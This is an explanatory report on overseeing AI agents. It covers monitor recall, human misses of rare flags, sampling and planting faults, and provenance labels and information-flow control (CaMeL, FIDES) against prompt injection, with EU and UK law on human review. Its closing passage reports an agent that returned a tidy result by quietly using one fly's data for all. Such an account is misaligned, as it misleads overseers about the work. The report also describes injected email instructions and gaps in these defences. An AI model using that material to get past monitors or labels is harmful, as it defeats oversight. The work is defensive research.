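In about 60% of the unnecessary rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that the review didn't make clear which restaurant it described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this objection and cut false alarms by 21 to 32 points in the three susceptible models when the explanation was most elaborate. Even with the names, these models' false alarms rose as the explanations grew longer.

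Chen and colleagues calculate that with equal numbers of good and bad items, a detailed explanation is worth including only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. This figure depends on how common bad items are. If one item in 1,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, each miss the explanation prevented would add about 15,000 false alarms.

People who read the explanations in the Magentic-UI experiments tended to find reasons to accept the agent's answer. The AI overseers in these tasks became more suspicious instead, so a monitor can react quite differently from the person it is meant to help. Neither result applies to faults that the evidence does not reveal, because the incriminating review was always available to read.

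### How people respond to rare targets

Whoever checks the flags has to stay alert while almost all of them turn out to be false. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people searching images. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, summarises the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005). People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

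The effect also appears among professionals. In a clinical study that Kunar describes, researchers slipped a mammogram known to show cancer into the normal workload, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results for even rarer targets in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

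Some misses are hasty button presses, but people miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they can correct their answers. When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to demand more evidence before they report one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention.

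In the earlier example, 1.8% of the flags the overseer checks are true. If the 30% miss rate applied, the overseer would recognise about six of the nine true flags, and a system with 90% recall would catch about 63% of the passages that matter. The true figure could be higher or lower, because reading a passage differs from scanning an image, but the calculation shows why the monitor's recall alone overstates what the overseer will catch. Flagging should still help with rarity, because without it only one passage in 1,000 would matter.

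### Ignored alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used automatic flags for years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that the drug interacts badly with another, and the doctor can override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 such alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92.2%.

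*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the usual explanation that false alerts make overriding a habit and doctors then overlook the true ones. The override rate does not prove this, because even a perfect reviewer would dismiss 98% of the flags in the example with 509 flags. The Saudi doctors had to give a reason for overriding, and the two most common were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Doctors who gave these reasons may have read the alert and acted on it. Someone would have to check the patients' records to find out how often they did.

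Override rates also vary widely. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* cites a range of 49% to 96% from other studies, but in its own sample of 46,212 medication alerts, doctors overrode 22% in the emergency room, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients.

Doctors may heed narrower alerts more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slower to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of these 2,361 alerts. The rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. It was 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, which suggests that doctors discount a warning if earlier experience seems to contradict it. An overseer who has approved the same kind of action many times without trouble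 may also discount a warning about it.

### Whether highlighting hides the rest

A flag could also do harm by drawing attention away from everything it doesn't mark. The clearest evidence again comes from mammograms, where software has long drawn boxes around suspicious areas. In earlier experiments that Kunar reviews, a box in the right place helped people find the cancer. But when the box was in the wrong place, or the software failed to mark a cancer, people missed far more cancers than they did without the software. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses one possible reason, which is that a misleading mark prompts people to stop searching too soon.

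Kunar then tested two ways of reducing the harm, with untrained participants viewing 1,000 images per condition, 10% of which contained a cancer. When participants could choose whether to see the boxes, they chose to see them on only 34% of images. When they had to search each image before seeing the boxes, they missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. However, in a separate eye-tracking study, readers examined less of the image on the first pass if they knew the software would check it next. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that emphasising the software's fallibility improved detection, so warnings may also help.

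There is less direct evidence for text. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) cites a 1974 study in which students remembered highlighted passages better than the rest of a document, and later work in which highlighting made paid annotators faster without changing their accuracy. Neither finding shows that readers neglected the unmarked text. The phone contract trial comes closer to showing this, because its summary table lowered people's scores on terms the table left out, even though the full contract was on the same page.

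The best-supported remedy is to search first and see the flags second, but an agent's overseer mostly can't do this because there is too much to search, which is why they use flags. It could work for small, important items, such as a plan or a list of deleted files. For the rest of the log, the overseer has no first impression to compare with the flags, so they need another way to find out what the flags missed.

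### What lawyers thought they had found

Lawyers had this problem long before AI agents. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands of pages that nobody can read in full. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured how well such a search worked in a real case, with just under 40,000 documents in an IBM search system.

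The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents. Across the 40 requests used to measure performance, the searches found an average of 20% of the relevant documents.

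To find the missing documents, the researchers drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain them. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. The average recall of 20% is an upper limit, because the rest of the collection could have held more relevant documents. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% across the requests.

The search had failed because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but the people who might have been to blame for it wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here". One technical problem appeared under five names, and the researchers spent over 40 hours following it from one name to the next without reaching the end.

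The lawyers had no reason to suspect any of this, because on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant. An overseer whose flags are mostly correct would be in the same position. Reviewing the flags shows their precision, but estimating recall also requires checking the material that nobody opened.

A modern monitor does not depend on exact words, so its recall should be much better than 20%. But the lawyers misjudged how much they had missed, and better software does not correct that error. People with something to hide had also chosen vaguer words, even though they had no search program to evade. An attacker who knows that a monitor will read a page has more reason to word it vaguely.

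Later legal software used lawyers' judgements on some documents to sort the others. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011), Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared this approach with reading every document, using five requests from a public test. On average, machine-assisted reviews found 77% of the relevant documents, and 85% of the documents they selected were relevant. Manual reviews averaged 59% and 32%. The difference in the share of relevant documents found could have been due to chance. Even so, on these figures the manual reviewers missed about four in ten relevant documents, which undermines the assumption that reading everything sets the standard.

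### Sampling what the monitor discarded

The usual check on such software is to have a person read a random sample of the documents it rejected. An organisation can do the same with passages that a monitor did not flag. If a share *q* of the unflagged passages matter, the chance that *n* random ones include none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 5%. An overseer who reads 300 random unflagged passages and finds none that matter can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged passages matter. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* sampled passages matter, the overseer can be 95% confident that the overall rate is below 3/*n*.

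This is a useful check for common faults, and at 100 words a passage, the sample takes only about two hours to read. It can also reveal kinds of fault that nobody had thought to look for, which a list of suspicious patterns cannot do.

A clean sample of 300 is nearly useless for rare faults. In the earlier example, the monitor found nine of the ten passages that mattered and missed one among the 9,491 it left unflagged. If 1% of the unflagged passages mattered, it would have missed about 95, and its recall would be 9% instead of 90%. A clean sample of 300 cannot distinguish between these two cases. It has only a 3% chance of including the one passage the monitor missed. To have a 95% chance, the overseer would need to read over 9,000 of the 9,491.

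Blair and Maron faced the same difficulty. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be unmanageably large. They sampled the most promising parts instead, which kept the sample manageable but gave them only an upper limit on recall. An overseer could likewise concentrate on passages that scored just below the monitor's threshold for flagging, but would learn little about those that scored far below it.

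An organisation can also combine samples from different days. If it read 300 passages a day for 100 days and found nothing, it could put the limit at 0.01%, or about one missed passage in a pile of this size. That would take roughly 200 hours of reading, and the result would hold only if the agent, the monitor and the material stayed much the same throughout. A fault could also destroy a database long before the sample was large enough to contain an example of it.

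### Planting faults to measure what gets missed

Planting faults lets an organisation measure a monitor's recall however rare real faults are, because it decides how many to plant. If it plants 100 and the monitor flags 90, the monitor's recall for faults of that kind is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 95%. If it plants 300 and the monitor flags them all, the miss rate is probably below 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for random sampling, but the 1% is a share of the faults, not of all the passages.

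Anthropic used one planted command per session to compare its classifier with human testers. Airports routinely plant test images. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require a system that projects false images of guns or explosives into X-rays of bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

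Planting may also make people better at the search. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for the letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 images with feedback, either spread among the ordinary ones or in a single block. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback.

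Few other remedies have worked as well. People still missed rare targets when an eye tracker pointed out areas they hadn't looked at, when researchers filmed them, and when the program made them wait before answering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier set of experiments tested seven approaches and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms.

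For the overseer with 509 flags, adding 50 planted faults that the monitor had flagged would raise the share of true flags from 1.8% to about 11%. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 16% of targets when targets were about that common and 30% when they were rarer. The extra flags would add about a tenth to the overseer's work and would show how often each overseer catches a fault, which an approval or override rate doesn't show.

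The planted faults have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the planted images. An overseer who practises on obviously dangerous commands might get no better at noticing an outdated instruction file. Faults planted to measure a monitor's performance also have to resemble real ones, because a monitor that catches every planted password leak could still miss every misleading statistic.

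SilentSwap offers a practical way to make realistic faults. A model proposed each change, and automatic tests confirmed that the change was real and the program's existing checks did not catch it. Human reviewers kept 486 of the model's 500 draft explanations without altering their meaning. Planting faults in a live system requires more care, because an agent might act on a false instruction before anyone removes it. Anthropic's vendor avoided this risk by changing only the text on the tester's screen.

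Someone still has to think of a fault before planting it. Blair and Maron could have planted documents that called the technical problem by its usual name, "trap correction", and the paralegals would have found every one. But nobody would have planted a document that called it the "air truck", the name engineers in another city used. Random sampling might have turned up that name if enough documents contained it. Planting and random sampling will both usually miss a rare, severe fault that nobody has imagined.

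## Labelling text by source and restricting what it can do

A provenance label depends only on a passage's source, so it can cover dangers that nobody has imagined, whereas a monitor can flag a passage only if it detects that the passage matters. Interfaces show these labels, usually as citations, so that readers can check a claim against its source. Software can also use them to limit what outside text can cause an agent to do, whether or not anyone reads that text.

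### Whether readers check citations

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the browsing of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

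Pew reran the searches in April to identify which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page. It also recorded only the first three links in each summary. Longer searches and those phrased as questions are more likely to produce a summary, which may explain part of the gap between 8% and 15%. Someone looking up a film's release date also has less reason to check a source than someone whose agent is about to place an order.

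*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust a chatbot's answers more. Each of 303 participants asked the chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. The answers came with no citations, one or five, and some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five did not raise it detectably more than one. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

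Participants checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address counted as a check, so this figure overstates how often participants read the source. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it.

The researchers searched Google for each finished answer and attached the top results as citations. Even the relevant citations were therefore not the chatbot's sources, though a reader would naturally assume they were.

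Even a genuine source may not support the claim it is cited for, as the EBU's study of AI assistants showed. In that study, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems. At that rate, a reader who checked the sources of ten answers chosen at random from 100 would check about three of the 31 faulty ones and miss about 28. Citations are also attached to claims, so a reader could not use them to find an outdated instruction that changed which tests an agent ran.

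### From marking text to enforcing rules

The first systems to use information about a text's source inside the software relied on the model to act on it. Two influential methods from 2024 are spotlighting, which marks tool output with special characters to help the model tell it apart from instructions, and the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to put privileged instructions ahead of any in less trusted text.

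These methods can make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that Spotlighting reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8% to 27.6% without reducing the number of tasks the model completed. With Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate rose from 11.9% to 14.9%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks succeeded every time against the instruction hierarchy combined with a related training method.

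A defence can also make an agent's work less complete. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found that models often avoid carrying out an injected instruction by ignoring content that the task needs. Measured by attack success rate, this is a good result, even if the user gets an incomplete summary.

Newer systems enforce the distinction outside the model, using a technique from the 1970s called information-flow control. Software labels each piece of data, passes the labels on to anything derived from it and checks them before the data can affect a sensitive action. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known examples. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models.

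*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from the outside text but has no tools. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the rules before each tool call. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this suits companies that can't retrain the model they use, because the protection is outside the model.

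*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which is more flexible. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and can read outside text if necessary, but reading it restricts what the model may do afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places both systems in the same line of research as two 2026 successors, NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry. NeuroTaint tracks outside influence through models as well as ordinary software, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the details of a sensitive tool call.

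### One email, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a named colleague. One email, from an outsider, includes an instruction to forward private messages to another address. Costa and colleagues use similar examples to explain FIDES.

The user's request is trusted. When the agent fetches the emails, the mail tool labels their contents as untrusted. FIDES stores them in its own memory and gives the planning model only a placeholder, such as "#read_emails_0". The planning model's input indicates that there are three emails but doesn't include their text.

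It then calls the quarantined model to summarise the text the placeholder stands for. This model reads the outsider's instruction, but it has no tools, so it cannot forward anything. FIDES labels the summary untrusted because it comes from untrusted text, and stores it behind a second placeholder.

Finally, the planning model issues a request to send the second placeholder to the colleague. Before the message goes out, FIDES checks that the decision to send it and the recipient's name both came from trusted text. Both came from the user's request, and the rule allows the body to be untrusted, so the message can go. If the planning model had opened the emails itself, its later decisions would all have counted as untrusted, and FIDES would have blocked the message.

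Costa and colleagues give data *z* derived from *x* and *y* the label ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), where ⊔ combines the two labels and keeps the restrictions of both. If either source is untrusted, so is the result. For confidentiality, each label is a list of permitted readers, and the combined label includes only the people on both lists.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both can therefore go only to Alex. The software stops the agent from sending it to Marco, and no person or model has to recognise that the figures are sensitive.

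Some tasks depend on what an email says. If a user asks the agent to create a calendar event only if someone has requested a meeting, FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and show the planning model only that answer. An outsider can still change the answer from no to yes, but cannot pass the planning model an instruction. Whoever writes the rules must decide whether that much influence is acceptable.

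### What the systems guarantee

FIDES's guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the quality of its work. Under the strictest rules, a consequential tool call goes ahead only if it derives entirely from trusted data, and information goes only to people allowed to read it. The email example uses a looser rule that allows an untrusted message body. Costa and colleagues point out that an outsider could then make the quarantined model write an empty summary, which FIDES would still send to the right person.

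The formal guarantee for confidential data, explicit secrecy, requires that if the same sequence of steps is run on two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, an outsider can't tell the results apart. This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public message, but someone could still infer a secret from which steps the agent chose to take or how long they took.

CaMeL mainly guarantees that outside text cannot add a tool call to the plan. The text can still affect which branch the agent follows, if the privileged model wrote a branch that depends on it. Separate rules control what data each call may use.

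These guarantees assume that the user, the planning model, the tools and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy, and that the labels and rules are correct. Incorrect labels are a practical problem. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label a tool, everything it returns loses protection without causing an error.

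An agent can also lose track of labels when it instructs another agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent received database records from one agent and summarized them in its instructions to another. The receiving agent treated those instructions as a trusted user's request, so untrusted text in the database could change what that agent did. The researchers' solution is to send instructions and data separately and have the software reject any instruction that includes tool output.

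### How much usefulness they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. All the agents in the table used GPT-4o.

| Tasks completed without an attack | No protection | Labels and rules only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
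| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Of the attacks on the unprotected agent, 152 succeeded, while none succeeded against either protected agent. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers excluded them because they did not count cases in which the rules allowed the action or the attack changed only some text. Zero therefore does not mean that outside text had no effect.

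The paper emphasises that FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than labels and rules alone. A buyer would probably also compare FIDES with an unprotected agent, and there the simple average of the four rows falls from 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, for example, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

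Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models, without any rules about data. On 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegated work to four others, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

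On a separate security benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it, and to zero with the separate channels. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark shows CaMeL's drawbacks for users of the strongest models but very little of its benefit to them.

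The reason to use it with those models is that it may stop attacks that the benchmark does not include. Preliminary results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) suggest that defences outside the model remain more effective when attackers adapt to them. An organisation has to decide whether that protection is worth having agents that complete fewer tasks.

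### Tasks that require acting on outside text

People often want an agent to follow instructions that it finds while doing a task. A checkout page may ask it to log in first, and the login page may ask for a code sent by email. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks of this kind. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison, while GPT-4o without protection completed 53%. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan before the agent has read anything, so the plan can't include steps that the agent could learn about only by reading the page.

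Stopping every attack is of little use if the agent never finishes a task. The test was also harder than ordinary use, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require the agent to change its plan. They count six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Costa and colleagues use a broader definition and classify about 20 of the 97 as dependent on what the agent reads, most of them in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the rules are meant to prevent.

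One solution is to write a plan with more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer screen, adding steps that check what the screen displays before the agent acts. The planning model still has to anticipate what the agent might find, and someone has to write suitable rules. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on Li and colleagues' tasks because each set of tasks would have needed extensive rules.

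### When everything becomes untrusted

FIDES can handle more of these tasks by letting the planning model read the outside text, but the untrusted label then spreads. In Microsoft's version, once an untrusted message enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes it. Most of the new text in an agent's context comes from tools, so an agent that reads the web could spend most of a long session with an untrusted context.

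At that point, the label no longer distinguishes between actions. The software can block every sensitive action, relax its rules or ask a person. Microsoft's version can turn a blocked action into an approval prompt, which brings back the approval fatigue that automatic rules could have prevented.

Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals different designs need. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model has access to the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. The table gives results for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The approval counts are totals for all completed tasks, and Prudentia's count is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

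| Design | Approvals | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

These are large savings, and they may be the best reason to use labels. An overseer who gets a third as many prompts has more time for each one. However, the researchers tested no human reviewers and assumed a reviewer would approve every legitimate action and stop every action caused by an attack. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands, so the guarantee becomes much weaker whenever a person has to decide.

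The prompts could at least be more informative. Microsoft suggests that a prompt could identify the untrusted source behind an action or the people who would gain access to the data. An overseer would find this much more useful than seeing only the command, but Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work. Tests with planted faults could show whether people catch more of them when given these prompts.

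Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can read the email once and mark it as trusted, and the agent can then complete all ten without a separate prompt for each. This makes good use of the user's limited attention, provided they read the email. Endorsing it unread is worse than carelessly approving a single action, because one click allows all ten actions and turns off the check on each of them.

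Checking the plan in advance could prevent some late interruptions. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, turns a CaMeL plan into a map of every path the agent could take and checks that map against the rules before any tool runs. If a security team requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can find a path that skips that approval and return the plan to the model to be fixed. It handles loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

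### False statements from trusted sources

A label records where text came from, which is often a poor guide to whether the text is true. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label files from private code repositories as trusted and files from public ones as untrusted. This rule is sensible against outside attackers, but it would also label outdated instruction files in a company's private code as trusted and a public page with the correct instructions as untrusted.

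Xu and Wu found that agents already tend to follow such files, and a trusted label would give the software no reason to intervene. A label showing when the file was last changed would be more useful against this fault, but old instructions are often still correct, so someone would have to compare the file with the code.

Labelling every doubtful source as untrusted would not solve the problem either. Suppose an agent compares suppliers using their websites and recommends one. All the websites are untrusted, so the label doesn't help the user find the one with a misleading claim. Restricting what the agent can do wouldn't block the recommendation, because writing one is allowed. Microsoft advises developers that ordinary tool calling is enough when an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

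### What an overseer can leave unread

Labels can replace reading when the harm would come from an action that can be specified in a rule in advance, and when it is clear from the user's request whether that action is allowed. Alex can keep the sales figures from Marco without reading Priya's email, and the software can enforce the same rule just as reliably across thousands of emails. This protects against leaks and unauthorised payments better than asking a person to review the text.

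When the right action depends on outside text, labels can show the overseer the few passages that need a decision. In the to-do list example, the overseer has one email to read and knows that ten actions depend on it. Whether this review is meaningful depends on how often people notice a bad item in the list, which the tests of Prudentia did not measure.

The overseer still has to check the work against its sources when it involves a supplier recommendation, an incomplete summary or an outdated instruction. Citations make that easier for the small share of people who use them. Most overseers don't yet have even the protection against harmful actions. GitHub Copilot's command-line version has experimental support for labels, but users have to switch it on, and it covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server.

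## When review counts as meaningful in law and in organisations

Rules and labels can't settle every action in advance, so some decisions still go to a person. Whether that person's approval counts depends partly on the area of law. Data-protection regulators disregard a token approval, but under contract law a signature is usually binding even if the signer never read the document.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

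Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
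- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

None of the five specifies what share of faults overseers must catch. A provider could largely meet the last two by including a stop button, even if the overseer never has a reason to press it. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

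These rules do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's general start date. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in education, asylum and criminal justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards meant to explain how to comply are also late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

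Most agents will probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that edits code or orders office supplies would not normally count as high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the second item on the list as a duty to display a notice about automation bias. They argue that the law should instead require measures that reduce the bias. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and time pressure. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but the duty concerning automation bias falls on providers.

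Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong approval does not prove that a reviewer is biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Testing reviewers with planted faults would avoid the second problem, because the right answer would be known in advance.

### Token involvement in data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that software makes alone, such as refusing someone credit, if they have legal or similarly serious effects on that person. Having an employee click "approve" does not necessarily lift the restriction. Under European guidelines, which the Dutch data-protection authority cites in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input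 on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the authority also warned that time pressure and unclear interfaces can affect the outcome.

Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. All this has to happen before the decision takes effect, and for every decision about a person.

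Employers often wrongly thought they met this standard. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment tools, most employers described their tools as supporting managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making them. In the ICO's case study, a manager was trained to review every candidate's score but concentrated on the "green" candidates and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button each time, so the same manager's review can be meaningful for some applicants and not for others.

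Rubber-stamping is not necessarily illegal in the UK. An employer can either review each candidate meaningfully or accept that the software decides and provide the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Getting this wrong can be expensive. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly EUR 825 million under Article 22 and a rule on informing people, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case covers 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

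These standards set strict requirements for reviewers' authority and the timing of review, but they don't require anyone to measure what reviewers miss. The ICO considers ad hoc spot-checks insufficient because the people whose cases nobody checks get no human involvement. An organisation can use sampling to measure how well its reviewers perform, but sampling doesn't give each person a review. An earlier ICO proposal came closer to a test of performance. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO proposed asking organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its output.

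The legal definition also gives organisations a reason to exaggerate the human role, because an organisation that can point to a convincing reviewer has fewer duties to the people affected. The campaign group EPIC objects that the ICO's guidance covers only consequential decisions with no meaningful human involvement, which EPIC considers an extremely narrow category.

Regulators are only beginning to apply these ideas to agents. In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations control AI agents, on themes including logging and who is legally responsible for the data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). An ICO director said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

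### When an unread signature binds

Contract law, by contrast, generally holds people to what they sign, even if they haven't read it. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded the seller's liability if the machine was faulty. The machine soon stopped working. The court held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, the form bound her whether or not she had read it. Other legal systems have similar rules, often called the duty to read. These rules don't require anyone to read the document, but a person who signs without reading it takes the risk.

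A signature binds people even if they have not read the contract, and the best defence of this rule is that others have to rely on signatures. If failing to read were an excuse, a buyer could escape any bad bargain by leaving the contract unread, and a seller could never be sure of a sale. Later laws soften the rule for consumers by making some unfair terms unenforceable, partly because people do not read them. Businesses get much less of this protection.

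Contract law protects the other party to a deal, who sees only the approval, while data-protection law protects the person the decision affects and so has to consider how the approval was made. An overseer's approval of an agent's work can therefore be too careless to count as oversight but still bind the company to a contract.

### A right answer from the wrong method

Neither body of law explains what a reviewer would have to look at. Passi and Singh approach that question in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) through fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks.

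One task used video of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average those figures across the group. It returned a tidy file with values inside the accepted range. The team then examined how the agent had worked and found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others, and that this fly happened to move at about the group's average speed.

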